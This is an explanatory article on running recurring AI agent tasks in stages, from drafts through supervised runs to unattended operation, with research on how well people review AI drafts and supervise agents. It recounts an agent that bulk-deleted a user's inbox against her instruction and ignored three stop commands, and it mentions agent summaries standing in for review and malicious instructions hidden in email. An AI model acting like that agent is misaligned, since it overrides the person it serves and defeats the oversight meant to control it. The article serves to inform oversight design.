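# Graduated autonomy for recurring AI agent tasks: drafts, supervised runs and unattended operation

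## Recurring agent tasks and the three ways to run them

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that produces text and also takes actions such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a message. A recurring agent task is a set of saved instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, either on a schedule or in response to an event. People use these tasks for routine work such as weekly reports, inbox triage and reminders. They write the instructions once, and the agent may then do the work with nobody watching. Graduated autonomy is a way to reach that point in steps. The agent first prepares drafts, then acts while a person supervises, and finally takes some actions alone.

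The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still do. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a model directs its own process and tool use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. The broad definition is enough for scheduled work because the risk comes from the agent's actions.

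### What a scheduled task consists of

An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call. One tool might search a mailbox and another might change a cell in a spreadsheet. A tool call is a response from the agent that makes a tool run. A connector links the agent to someone's account on an outside service, such as Gmail or Slack, and supplies tools for reading and writing there. Many agents also work in a sandbox. *Agentic and autonomous work*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, defines a sandbox as a limited space where the agent can reach only the files, tools and systems that someone has granted it.

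A trigger, either a set time or an event such as a new email, starts the task, and each execution is called a run. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs recurring tasks in the cloud, each run normally opens a new session, so the agent has only the saved instructions and whatever it looks up. OpenAI's *Automations*, the guide to scheduled work in its coding agent Codex, also describes runs that return to the same conversation and keep its context.

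A user who schedules a task saves instructions, permissions and a cadence, such as hourly or weekly. The instructions are a prompt in ordinary language, and they have to be complete because nobody may be there to explain them when the task runs. Permissions are easier to overlook. Anthropic's form for creating a cloud task includes every connector on the user's account by default, and the agent can write through them as well as read. Messages it sends carry the user's name. GitLab, a platform that hosts software projects, instead gives each automation its own service account with limited permissions, so a team can tell the agent's work from a colleague's.

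Anthropic's system treats a saved prompt as the agent's assignment, but not as consent to any action during the run. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design with a similar separation. The owner signs a standing delegation that records the agent's identity, its maximum scope, the interval between runs and an expiry date. The delegation cannot execute anything and only allows the system to issue a short-lived authorization for each run.

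By late 2026 several vendors offered scheduled agents, many of them still as previews. Anthropic had cloud tasks for Claude Code in research preview, and its *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes the equivalent for its office-work agent, available on all paid plans. Another Anthropic version ran on the user's own machine, which had to be awake. ChatGPT allowed up to 3 active tasks on a free account and 15 on the largest plans, and paying users could also start tasks from events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Codex had separate automations, and OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced agents that a whole team shares. GitLab's scheduled automations, in beta, could run as often as every 15 minutes. Mistral AI's *Schedule tasks* describes a preview in which tasks could run at intervals from daily to yearly.

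### The Monday task

Suppose a company sells a service on yearly contracts and runs an agent every Monday at 8:00. The agent opens a customer spreadsheet, reads each contract's expiry date, and searches a mailbox for what those customers wrote during the past week. It then posts a summary to an internal channel, updates each customer's status in a shared tracker, and emails the customers whose contracts expire within 30 days, a limit set in the saved instructions.

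A schedule triggers this task, which needs connectors for the spreadsheet, the mailbox, the internal channel and the tracker. Reading the spreadsheet and the mailbox affects nobody, but all three outputs affect people: colleagues read the summary, other teams rely on the tracker, and customers receive the emails.

A company could automate part of this without an agent. A short scheduled script, which runs the same code each time, could find every date within the next 30 days and send each customer the same template. It could not read a customer's complaint about an outage and conclude that this is a bad time for a cheerful reminder. That kind of judgment is the reason for using an agent. But Snowflake, a data company that itself sells scheduled agents, notes that an agent with a free-form prompt chooses its own approach, so its output drifts from run to run, whereas a scheduled query returns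 the same shape of result each time and fails visibly when it breaks.

For that reason, many scheduled jobs should not use an agent. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for personal agents, provides four modes for scheduled work, and the simplest sends a prewritten message without calling a model. *Good to Go* (2026) points out that a periodic task needs the correct sequence of tool calls every time, but a language model's output is partly random. It also calculates that a task running every half hour makes 1,440 model calls a month. It proposes recording the steps of one run and replaying them exactly, which turns the agent's work back into something like an ordinary program. This suits a job whose steps never change. The Monday task is only partly like that, because whom to email depends on what customers wrote.

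### What repetition adds

Someone who makes a one-off request to an agent is waiting for the result and will probably notice if it is clearly wrong. If a manager asks which contracts expire soon and the agent lists a customer who renewed yesterday, the manager can correct it. In a scheduled task, the same mistake goes out with nobody waiting for it, and it may go out again on the next run.

Agents do repeat their mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs in which agents worked on the same questions several times. Overall, consistent behavior was associated with correct answers, but on the 36 hardest questions the relation reversed. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on one of these questions, it ended with an answer scored as wrong. Some of those 52 were not true errors, but the paper attributes about 70% of them to an agent confidently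 committing to a wrong answer. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old or older, and the rate for current models may well differ. Still, the result is a reason not to treat consistency from week to week as a sign of correctness.

Agents can also fail by behaving inconsistently. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether an agent behaves the same way when given the same task twice, and gives duplicate emails as an example of the harm when it does not. In the Monday task, a customer could receive two reminders because the agent in the second run did not check for the first. A recurring task can go wrong in the same way every week or in only one week out of ten, and a person who closely reads a single run may miss the occasional failure.

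Instructions can also go out of date. They are written for a particular spreadsheet and tracker. If a colleague later renames a column, or the company starts to offer two-year contracts, the instructions may no longer fit even though nobody has edited them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills (saved procedures that an agent can reuse), describes this drift as a way that correct skills can fail over time. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues that a skill fails when a change breaks an assumption that the skill depends on, so a new column that the agent never reads is harmless. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), on skills written for software repositories, points out that an outdated skill may produce no error log, which leaves a repair system with nothing to react to.

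A person who looked at each run would catch some of this, but with a schedule, people no longer have an occasion to look. According to Apache Magpie, without an observer nobody stops a small error before later steps build on it or notices when a malicious instruction hidden in an email steers the agent. The run history is a poor substitute if people read only the status. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, "Succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure. A blocked network request or a missing connector appears only in the transcript, so a Monday run that could not open the tracker may still be marked "Succeeded".

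### When a person sees the action

One question separates the three ways of running a task: when does a person see an action, relative to its effect?

In draft-first mode, the agent prepares the action and a person decides whether it takes effect. At 8:05 the reminder emails are in a drafts folder, and an account manager sends, rewrites or deletes them. In a supervised run, the agent itself acts, and a person watches, approves actions or checks each result promptly. The account manager watches the emails go out or reads the sent folder straight afterwards. In an unattended run, the agent sends the emails with no person present and no approval of the individual messages, so a customer may well read one before anybody at the company does.

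Drafts and supervised runs overlap. Agents often stop for an approval prompt, a pause in which a person allows or refuses one action. The person then sees the action before it takes effect, as with a draft, but the run is supervised because somebody is there to answer while it is in progress. If nobody is there, the outcome depends on the product. OpenAI's scheduled tasks pause until the user reviews the action. According to Anthropic, a Cowork task may wait or may finish without the tool. A company that planned a supervised run but had nobody watching could therefore find the tracker up to date and the emails still waiting at noon. To avoid such stalls, users can grant a standing approval, a saved permission that lets later runs take a kind of action without asking. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other programs, concludes that the operator of a scheduled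 job has to decide beforehand which capabilities the agent will have and how failures will come to light.

Other schemes draw similar distinctions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes levels at which an agent can only propose actions, acts after human approval, or acts alone within set bounds. The idea of such levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles that became known for its ten-step scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

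Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without user involvement, and they base their levels on five roles a user can take. The last column below adds the nearest stage for a recurring task.

| User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent needs | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Planning by the user; a request or approval before each action | Draft-first mode, in part |
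| Collaborator | Shares planning and work; can take over at any point | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | Supervised run, watched throughout |
| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and works | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Supervised run, with questions along the way |
| Approver | Steps in for blockers and consequential actions | Approval prompts, with conditions the user can set | Supervised run, with approval prompts |
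| Observer | Reads activity logs | An emergency off switch | Unattended run |

The roles match the stages only loosely, because a role describes a person's share of the whole job, including planning, while a stage describes a single moment. In draft-first mode, for example, an agent that reads the spreadsheet, picks the customers and writes the emails has done nearly all the planning, far more than an operator would leave to it. But it cannot send anything without a person, who therefore keeps an operator's control. The observer's role is also stricter than an unattended run needs to be. Feng and colleagues let the observer intervene only with the off switch, while some scheduled products can still stop and ask. Codex automations are closer to the strict version, because OpenAI runs them with approval prompts turned off wherever the organization's policy permits.

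Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They show how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would behave at each of the five levels. Somebody could likewise move the Monday task from drafts to unattended emails by changing only a permission, so the right stage depends on more than the agent's skill.

### Autonomy attaches to the action

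The stages work better when they are set for each kind of action within a task than for the task as a whole. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that software teams set autonomy for each class of work, in writing, and revise it as they learn. In its worked example, routine updates to third-party software packages run without a person, while any change to the login system needs a human-approved plan and step-by-step review. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) likewise sets autonomy separately for each skill. An agent cannot promote itself to a higher tier, because promotion requires evidence of competence at that particular skill and a recorded human authorization. Both are proposals, and neither example measures whether the finer division prevents errors.

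Current products already come close to letting users choose how each part of a task runs. Mistral AI lets users grant standing approval for individual connector actions, and Anthropic lets them set a single connector tool to "Always ask". On the same Monday, the agent could post the summary with nobody present, update the tracker while a colleague watches, and leave the emails as drafts, so neither "supervised" nor "unattended" would describe the whole task.

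The division has to be this fine because, for example, a permission covering the whole mailbox would let the agent both read and send mail. The agent must read mail in every run, but it needs to send mail only for the third output. Even with separate permissions, the three outputs share their inputs, so if the agent misreads an expiry date, the error goes into the summary, the tracker and the email. The draft email may be the only place where a person sees the error before it takes effect.

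## Draft-first mode: the agent prepares, a person decides

A draft is an action that an agent has prepared but that has no effect outside the reviewer's own space until someone releases it. That space is any place that only the reviewer reads and no other person or program acts on, such as a private drafts folder. In the Monday task, the reminder emails are drafts while they sit unsent in the account manager's mailbox. An email that goes out after ten minutes unless someone cancels it is not a draft, because nobody has to release it.

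### The forms a draft can take

The simplest form of draft-first mode is an unsent email in a drafts folder. Lindy, a company that sells office agents, offers this for Gmail alongside approval prompts. A prompt pauses the run until somebody answers it, but with a saved draft the agent can finish and the person can send the email hours later.

Software teams keep several versions of a project side by side, so a draft can take two more forms. One is a separate branch or working copy, where the agent can change files without affecting the main version. Replit, a platform for building apps, runs each agent task in an isolated copy of the project. When a task reaches the state "Ready", the user reads the work log and test results, tries a preview, and then applies or dismisses the changes. The other form is a draft pull request, which asks colleagues to consider merging a branch but marks the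 work as unfinished. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool starts the agent when errors pass a threshold. The agent compares the error with recent changes, writes a fix, and opens a draft pull request with a link to the alert, so the engineer on duty starts with a proposed fix to review.

Apache Magpie's *Lesson 9 — Agentic and autonomous work* describes a nightly sweep that classifies 40 issues (bug reports or change requests) and proposes new labels for them. The lesson recommends listing the proposals with a checkbox for each, so that a maintainer can approve, skip or edit each one in the morning. The same format would suit the tracker in the Monday task, with one line for each customer whose status the agent proposes to change.

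The most general form of draft-first mode is a queue of pending actions. Coworker's *Understanding Draft Actions for write operations*, a guide to a workplace agent, describes a preview card for any action that would create, update or send something in a connected tool. The card shows the service, a plain summary, and every relevant field, such as the recipient or the record to change. The user clicks Execute, Edit or Dismiss, and a log records the outcome of each action.

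### Plans, dry runs and shadow runs

Tasks in the "Drafts" column of Replit's task board contain only a title, a description and a plan, and the agent has not started building. Approving a plan authorizes work that nobody has seen yet, so a plan is not a draft in the sense used here. An account manager who approves "email every customer whose contract expires within 30 days" has not read any of the emails, and the agent can still misread a date when carrying out the plan.

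A dry run reports what a procedure would do without doing it. An inbox tool listed in Open Skill Index's *Claude-skill-registry inbox-assistant* can preview which emails a filter would delete, and the user then reruns the command with a confirmation option. If the tool is an ordinary program and the inbox has not changed, the second run does what the preview showed. An agent may write a different email on the second run, but a draft avoids this problem because the person releases the same text they read.

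In a shadow run, the agent does the job on real data while a person still does it as usual, and someone compares the results. The account manager might write the reminders by hand for four weeks while a colleague checks them against the agent's versions. This saves no work, but it measures agreement without letting the agent influence the person. An exercise in Apache Magpie's lesson describes a similar case, in which a tool has classified issues for three months and matched the maintainers' decisions 96% of the time. That figure would mean less if the maintainers saw the proposed labels before deciding, because people tend to accept suggestions they have already been shown.

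### An instruction not to send, or no way to send

A user can set up draft-first mode in two ways. One is to write "prepare the emails but do not send them" in the saved instructions and leave the agent with a tool that sends email. The other is to withhold permission to send, so the agent has a tool for saving drafts but none for sending. The results would be the same on most runs, but the instruction works only if it is still in the model's context and the model follows it when it acts.

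In February 2026, an AI agent began clearing out Summer Yue's inbox in bulk without approval. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, and was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. The inbox's only protection was an instruction to check it and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident. One of the agent's commands carried a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it continued. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

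Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the damage reached hundreds of emails and that Yue stopped it by killing the processes on the machine. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent running out of room compresses the earlier part of its session, and the agent lost the instruction.

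That explanation may be wrong. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the order and had violated it. But a model's account of its own past behavior is weak evidence, and the agent may have just reread the instruction in the conversation. Yue had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand, and wondered whether some remained. The only public evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots, so outsiders can't determine the cause.

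Whichever explanation is right, the agent could act because it had permission. Yan (2026) cites the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. With read-only access, the same failure could have produced, at worst, a bad list of suggestions. To prevent a repeat, the agent saved another instruction in its memory, a "hard rule" to show a plan and get approval before acting.

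Products mix the two methods, and users cannot always tell which one they are relying on. Anthropic's cloud tasks push code to branches whose names begin with "claude/" unless a prompt directs them elsewhere. To enforce the limit, the user needs a branch protection rule on GitHub, and even that does not stop the agent if the user's account can bypass the rule. Coworker's software holds each action until the user clicks, so approval does not depend on the model requesting it. But a user can turn this off for a whole service, and the Gmail setting covers both drafting and sending. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks involved* reports that Claude, too, can now send email without approval if the user allows it.

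Withholding a permission can also fail to block the action. An agent with no email tool may still be able to create a calendar event that emails an invitation to a customer, or run commands in a terminal, as Yue's agent did. Whoever sets up the task has to check every tool, including those with harmless names, for ways to reach outside people or systems.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent writes the Monday summary in a shared document under the heading "DRAFT". Colleagues read that a customer is likely to leave, and one of them cancels a planned visit. The document was still only a draft for customers, but it had already affected what colleagues did. Similarly, in Apache Magpie's lesson, a comment on a contributor's code is a proposal if only the maintainer can see it and an action if the contributor can see it. Anthropic applies a similar test to artifacts, the pages its agent publishes.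 In one permission mode, a scheduled run can update a shared page without asking only if viewers do not automatically see each new version, among other conditions.

A draft can also be correct at 8:05 and wrong by the time someone approves it. Lindy promotes the ability to send a draft whenever the user is ready, but a customer may renew at noon and still receive a reminder at three, because the account manager approved the wording and nobody checked that the contract was still about to expire. Each draft could carry an expiry time, and the software could check the date in the spreadsheet again just before sending. Replit has a related problem with code, because its agent automatically resolves conflicts when it merges changes from several tasks. The merged result may differ from what the user approved, and Replit advises users to wait until merging has finished before judging it.

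Coworker shows an "Execute All" button as soon as two actions are pending, so a person can send a queue of forty drafted emails with one click. That click is the only decision, and the person may have read all forty emails carefully or none of them. If nobody reads them, the run is effectively unattended, only delayed. A single click is easier to defend for forty small label changes, which a person can scan in one list, than for forty emails to customers with different histories. Over time, approval fatigue makes people more likely to click without reading.

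### How well people check AI drafts

Reviewing drafts removes errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that having clinicians check speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Most research on drafts comes from medicine, where doctors now answer many patient messages with AI help, and much of that research is less encouraging.

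In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a typo in the name of a medication, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. One doctor caught all four. On average, each doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. The study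 was small and put no real patients at risk. Every doctor worked from drafts, so it cannot show how many of these errors they would have made unaided.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would have missed most of the failures. Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. Participants with stronger Python skills did better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.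 The account manager who knows the customers is therefore probably a better reviewer than a colleague who knows AI agents.

In that study, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests that in weekly work, one correct run may be enough to undo the caution that a failed one produced.

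In Yan's experiment, 34 participants reviewed an agent's pending actions rather than its finished work. Each had to allow or refuse 18 actions that the agent proposed during a simulated day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked about 60% of those seven. Twelve participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 30 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport. Not every approval was necessarily an oversight, since some participants may have liked the extra help.

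Reviewers catch glaring errors more easily than subtle ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated system checked 1,570 drafted replies for errors. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the rest. Clinicians evidently rejected many bad drafts, such as those with the wrong patient's name. But a few subtle errors, including a failure to refer a patient for urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

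A reviewer also needs the evidence behind a draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examines beginners who edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind audiences. Most left some subtle errors in place, and the AI's wording influenced how they described things. A mention of chili sauce came from text that the editing screen did not show, so editors could not check it directly. In the Monday task, each draft email should appear next to the spreadsheet row it relies on. But a better display is not enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

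Omissions are a separate difficulty because if the agent overlooks a customer, there is no draft to review. *For the record* suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot. In the study by Biro and colleagues, however, doctors caught them about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A second AI model is a poor substitute for the doctor at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers pairs of clinical notes, one intact and one with an error, and measured how often they scored the flawed note lower. The reviewers reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing, where 0.5 is chance. They did better when they first listed the facts that the note should contain and then looked for each one. For the same reason, the account manager should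 get a list of every contract expiring within 30 days, with a draft or a reason for skipping beside each name.

### The argument for starting with drafts

The argument's first premise, and the easiest to accept, is that new instructions will fail in ways their author did not foresee. Yue works on AI alignment and had tested the workflow for weeks, but it still failed on the first inbox of realistic size.

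Draft-first mode also assumes that preventing an error is easier than repairing it. That is true of an email that wrongly tells a loyal customer their contract is about to lapse. It is doubtful for the internal summary, where a one-line correction is usually enough, so this assumption supports using drafts for only some actions.

Draft-first mode also depends on the reviewer catching enough errors to matter. *Regulating the drafting fiction* finds that official guidance on AI note-taking in medicine treats the clinician's check as the central safeguard. But in the experiments, review removed many errors and left a substantial share of the subtle ones. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying only about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more verified less.

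Draft-first mode also assumes that corrections improve later runs. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or from AI drafts. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. A user can write that kind of correction into the saved instructions once, and the agent can apply it in every later run. Doctors who told the AI what to change spent less effort than those who edited the text themselves, but they were less precise and introduced errors.

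The main objection is that reviewing a draft can take as long as doing the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and concludes that editing AI replies may take doctors longer than writing their own. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often lacked clinical context. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 earlier studies, many of which used older models, and finds that time savings were inconsistent and nearly every draft was edited.

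Better drafts may not solve this. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and changed only about 8% of the content, yet total review time did not fall because they still had to verify everything. Some of the eight surgical staff in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* likewise said that preparing a chart took about as long as before. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much review limits the time saved. In a set of professional tasks assembled by OpenAI, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one. If the expert reviews every output, even an AI that works instantly and perfectly makes the job at most 3.7 times faster.

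Lijo also models when checking a draft saves more time than it takes. In the model, *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error, *κ* is the average number of minutes needed to find an error when there is one, *R* is the minutes needed to fix it, and *c* is the minutes lost if it gets through. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q*/*κ*, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *q* is greater than *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

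Suppose that finding an error in a reminder takes one minute on average, fixing it takes two, and a wrong email leads to an hour of apologies. The threshold is then 1/58, or about 1.7%. If one draft in ten is wrong, the best use of time is to spend about 1.8 minutes on each email. In this model, 1.7% of emails still go out with errors, whatever the agent's error rate, as long as that rate is above the threshold. A better agent therefore shortens the review but doesn't make the emails more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold, when checking is no longer worth the time. The model assumes that reviewers choose their checking time sensibly, and Lijo's experiment tested AI reviewers rather than people.

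In the first weeks nobody knows the error rate, and underestimating it can waste more time than overestimating it. With these numbers and a true rate of 10%, an account manager who believes the rate is 1% will not check the drafts at all and loses about 3 minutes per email, including time spent apologizing. One who expects every draft to be wrong checks for too long and loses about 1.4 minutes per email.

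## Supervised runs: watching the agent act

Some faults appear only when the agent acts. Reviewing a draft email cannot show that the agent will later write a customer's new status into the wrong row of the tracker, or that a tool will fail halfway through a batch. In a supervised run, a person can see such faults and respond as they happen, but the agent's actions still affect customers and colleagues.

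The earlier a person steps in, the more harm they can prevent. An account manager who approves each email before it is sent has about as much control as they would with a draft, but one who watches and interrupts can stop only the emails that haven't been sent yet. If the agent sends twelve emails, one every few seconds, three or four may be gone before the manager notices that the first was wrong. Interrupting also requires a stop control within reach, which Summer Yue did not have when OpenClaw was clearing out the inbox.

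Checking afterwards doesn't prevent errors, but it may be enough for the tracker if somebody corrects any wrong status before anyone relies on it. For example, if the sales team opens the tracker at 9:00, a check at 8:15 leaves time for corrections. The manager should look at the tracker itself and the sent folder, because the agent's own report may be wrong. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an essay on coding agents, Osmani (2026) calls accepting an agent's summary in place of a review "summary substitution".

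*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites several systems in which a person and an agent working together did better than the agent alone. But it adds that people must be able to find unwanted behavior and react to it effectively.

### How vendors advise users to start

In its guide to Codex automations, OpenAI recommends testing a prompt by hand in an ordinary conversation before scheduling it. The user checks that the prompt is clear and limited to the right job, that the model and tools behave as expected, and that the resulting changes are easy to review. Once the schedule is running, the user should read the first few outputs and adjust the prompt or how often it runs. OpenAI does not say how many outputs to read, and the right number depends on how much a series of runs without errors can show about the agent's reliability.

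During the manual test, Codex may ask for approval and the user can give it. Scheduled runs normally have approval prompts turned off, so the sandbox settings and a list of permitted commands determine what the agent can do. In read-only mode, any attempt to change a file or use the network fails, so a step that the user approved in the test may fail on the schedule. With full access, Codex can change files, run commands and use the network without asking. The first scheduled runs therefore need close review, even if the test went perfectly.

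For scheduled tasks in its desktop app, Anthropic instead advises users to create the task, click "Run now", watch for permission prompts and select "always allow" for each one. Later runs skip most of those prompts, so they are less likely to stall.

This method covers only the actions the agent takes during the first run. Suppose the account manager clicks "Run now" in a week when no contract is within 30 days of expiring. The agent posts the summary and updates the tracker but never uses the email tool, so no email prompt appears. Three weeks later the first reminder is due, and the run stalls because nobody is there to answer the prompt. A trial on a copy of the spreadsheet, with a few early expiry dates and colleagues' addresses in place of customers', would trigger the email prompt.

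### Approvals that outlast the run

Selecting "always allow" during a supervised run creates a standing approval that also applies to later runs nobody supervises. Users who follow Anthropic's advice make this decision on the first run, when they know least about how the task behaves. This hardly matters for reading the spreadsheet, but it matters for the email tool. The manager may have seen only one reminder to one customer, while the saved approval could cover every email the task ever sends, regardless of content or recipient.

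The manager can postpone this decision while somebody is supervising the runs. The supervisor can answer the prompts, allowing each email individually for several weeks, and save an approval only when the company is ready to let the emails go out unsupervised.

Approvals can also be too broad. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who, for convenience, gave standing permission for all shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or for any Python script. Such a rule permits nearly anything a program can do. In auto mode, a second AI model screens the agent's actions. When a user switches to it, Claude Code drops these broad rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the screening, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run code formatters. Osmani calls this general pattern "permission laundering", in which people tire of prompts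 and grant much wider access than the work needs.

Users can also revoke standing approvals in the desktop app, where each task's page has an "Always allowed" panel listing the approvals saved for that task. But allow rules in a user's general Claude Code settings also apply to scheduled tasks, so an action revoked in the panel may still run without a prompt if those settings allow it.

The effect of "always allow" depends on the action being approved. For edits to files in the task's folder, it lasts only for the current session, and the user has to change the task's permission mode to stop later runs from prompting. Tools marked as requiring user interaction don't offer "always allow" and prompt on every call, so a scheduled run that uses one stalls each time.

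The panel is worth reviewing whenever somebody edits the agent's instructions. If the company later asks the agent to announce price increases, an approval the manager saved for reminders may also let it send those messages. Saved approvals could also expire, like the standing delegations in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest body of data on how people supervise an agent. Anthropic analyzed interactive sessions in Claude Code, where it can follow the work from start to finish. Users approve each action by default, but they can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

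More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people supervise less often but direct their attention better. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this interpretation some support. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though better models may account for much of that improvement.

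The same numbers could also mean that users become less careful with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, emphasizes that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The share of sessions without approvals more than doubled, while interruptions rose by only about four per hundred turns. Some of those interruptions may replace refusals that users would once have given at a prompt. Others had little to do with catching errors. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data don't show whether experienced users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

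A second set of Anthropic's data, on agents that its customers built, shows less human involvement in harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is a good explanation, but it also means that people check individual steps least when the finished work is hardest to check.

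The study did not measure how many errors got past these users, so it can't show which reading is right. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the rise in auto-approval may partly reflect people changing a default setting they never liked. The auto-approval and interruption figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by publication in February, a user had to average about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

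The findings only partly apply to the Monday task. Most of these users were writing software, which they could test, but an account manager can't test whether a reminder was tactful. Anthropic expects the shift away from approvals to happen more slowly, or take another form, when checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Someone supervising a run can also answer the agent's questions straight away. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In the Monday task, the agent might ask whether to send a reminder to a customer who has just complained about an outage.

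### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's discussion of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high rate could reflect inattention, but careful users would also accept nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless, and dangerous actions do seem to be rare. When Anthropic tested its automatic screening on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the screening blocked 0.4% of them, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false alarms. For a separate test on real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the company had only 52 examples.

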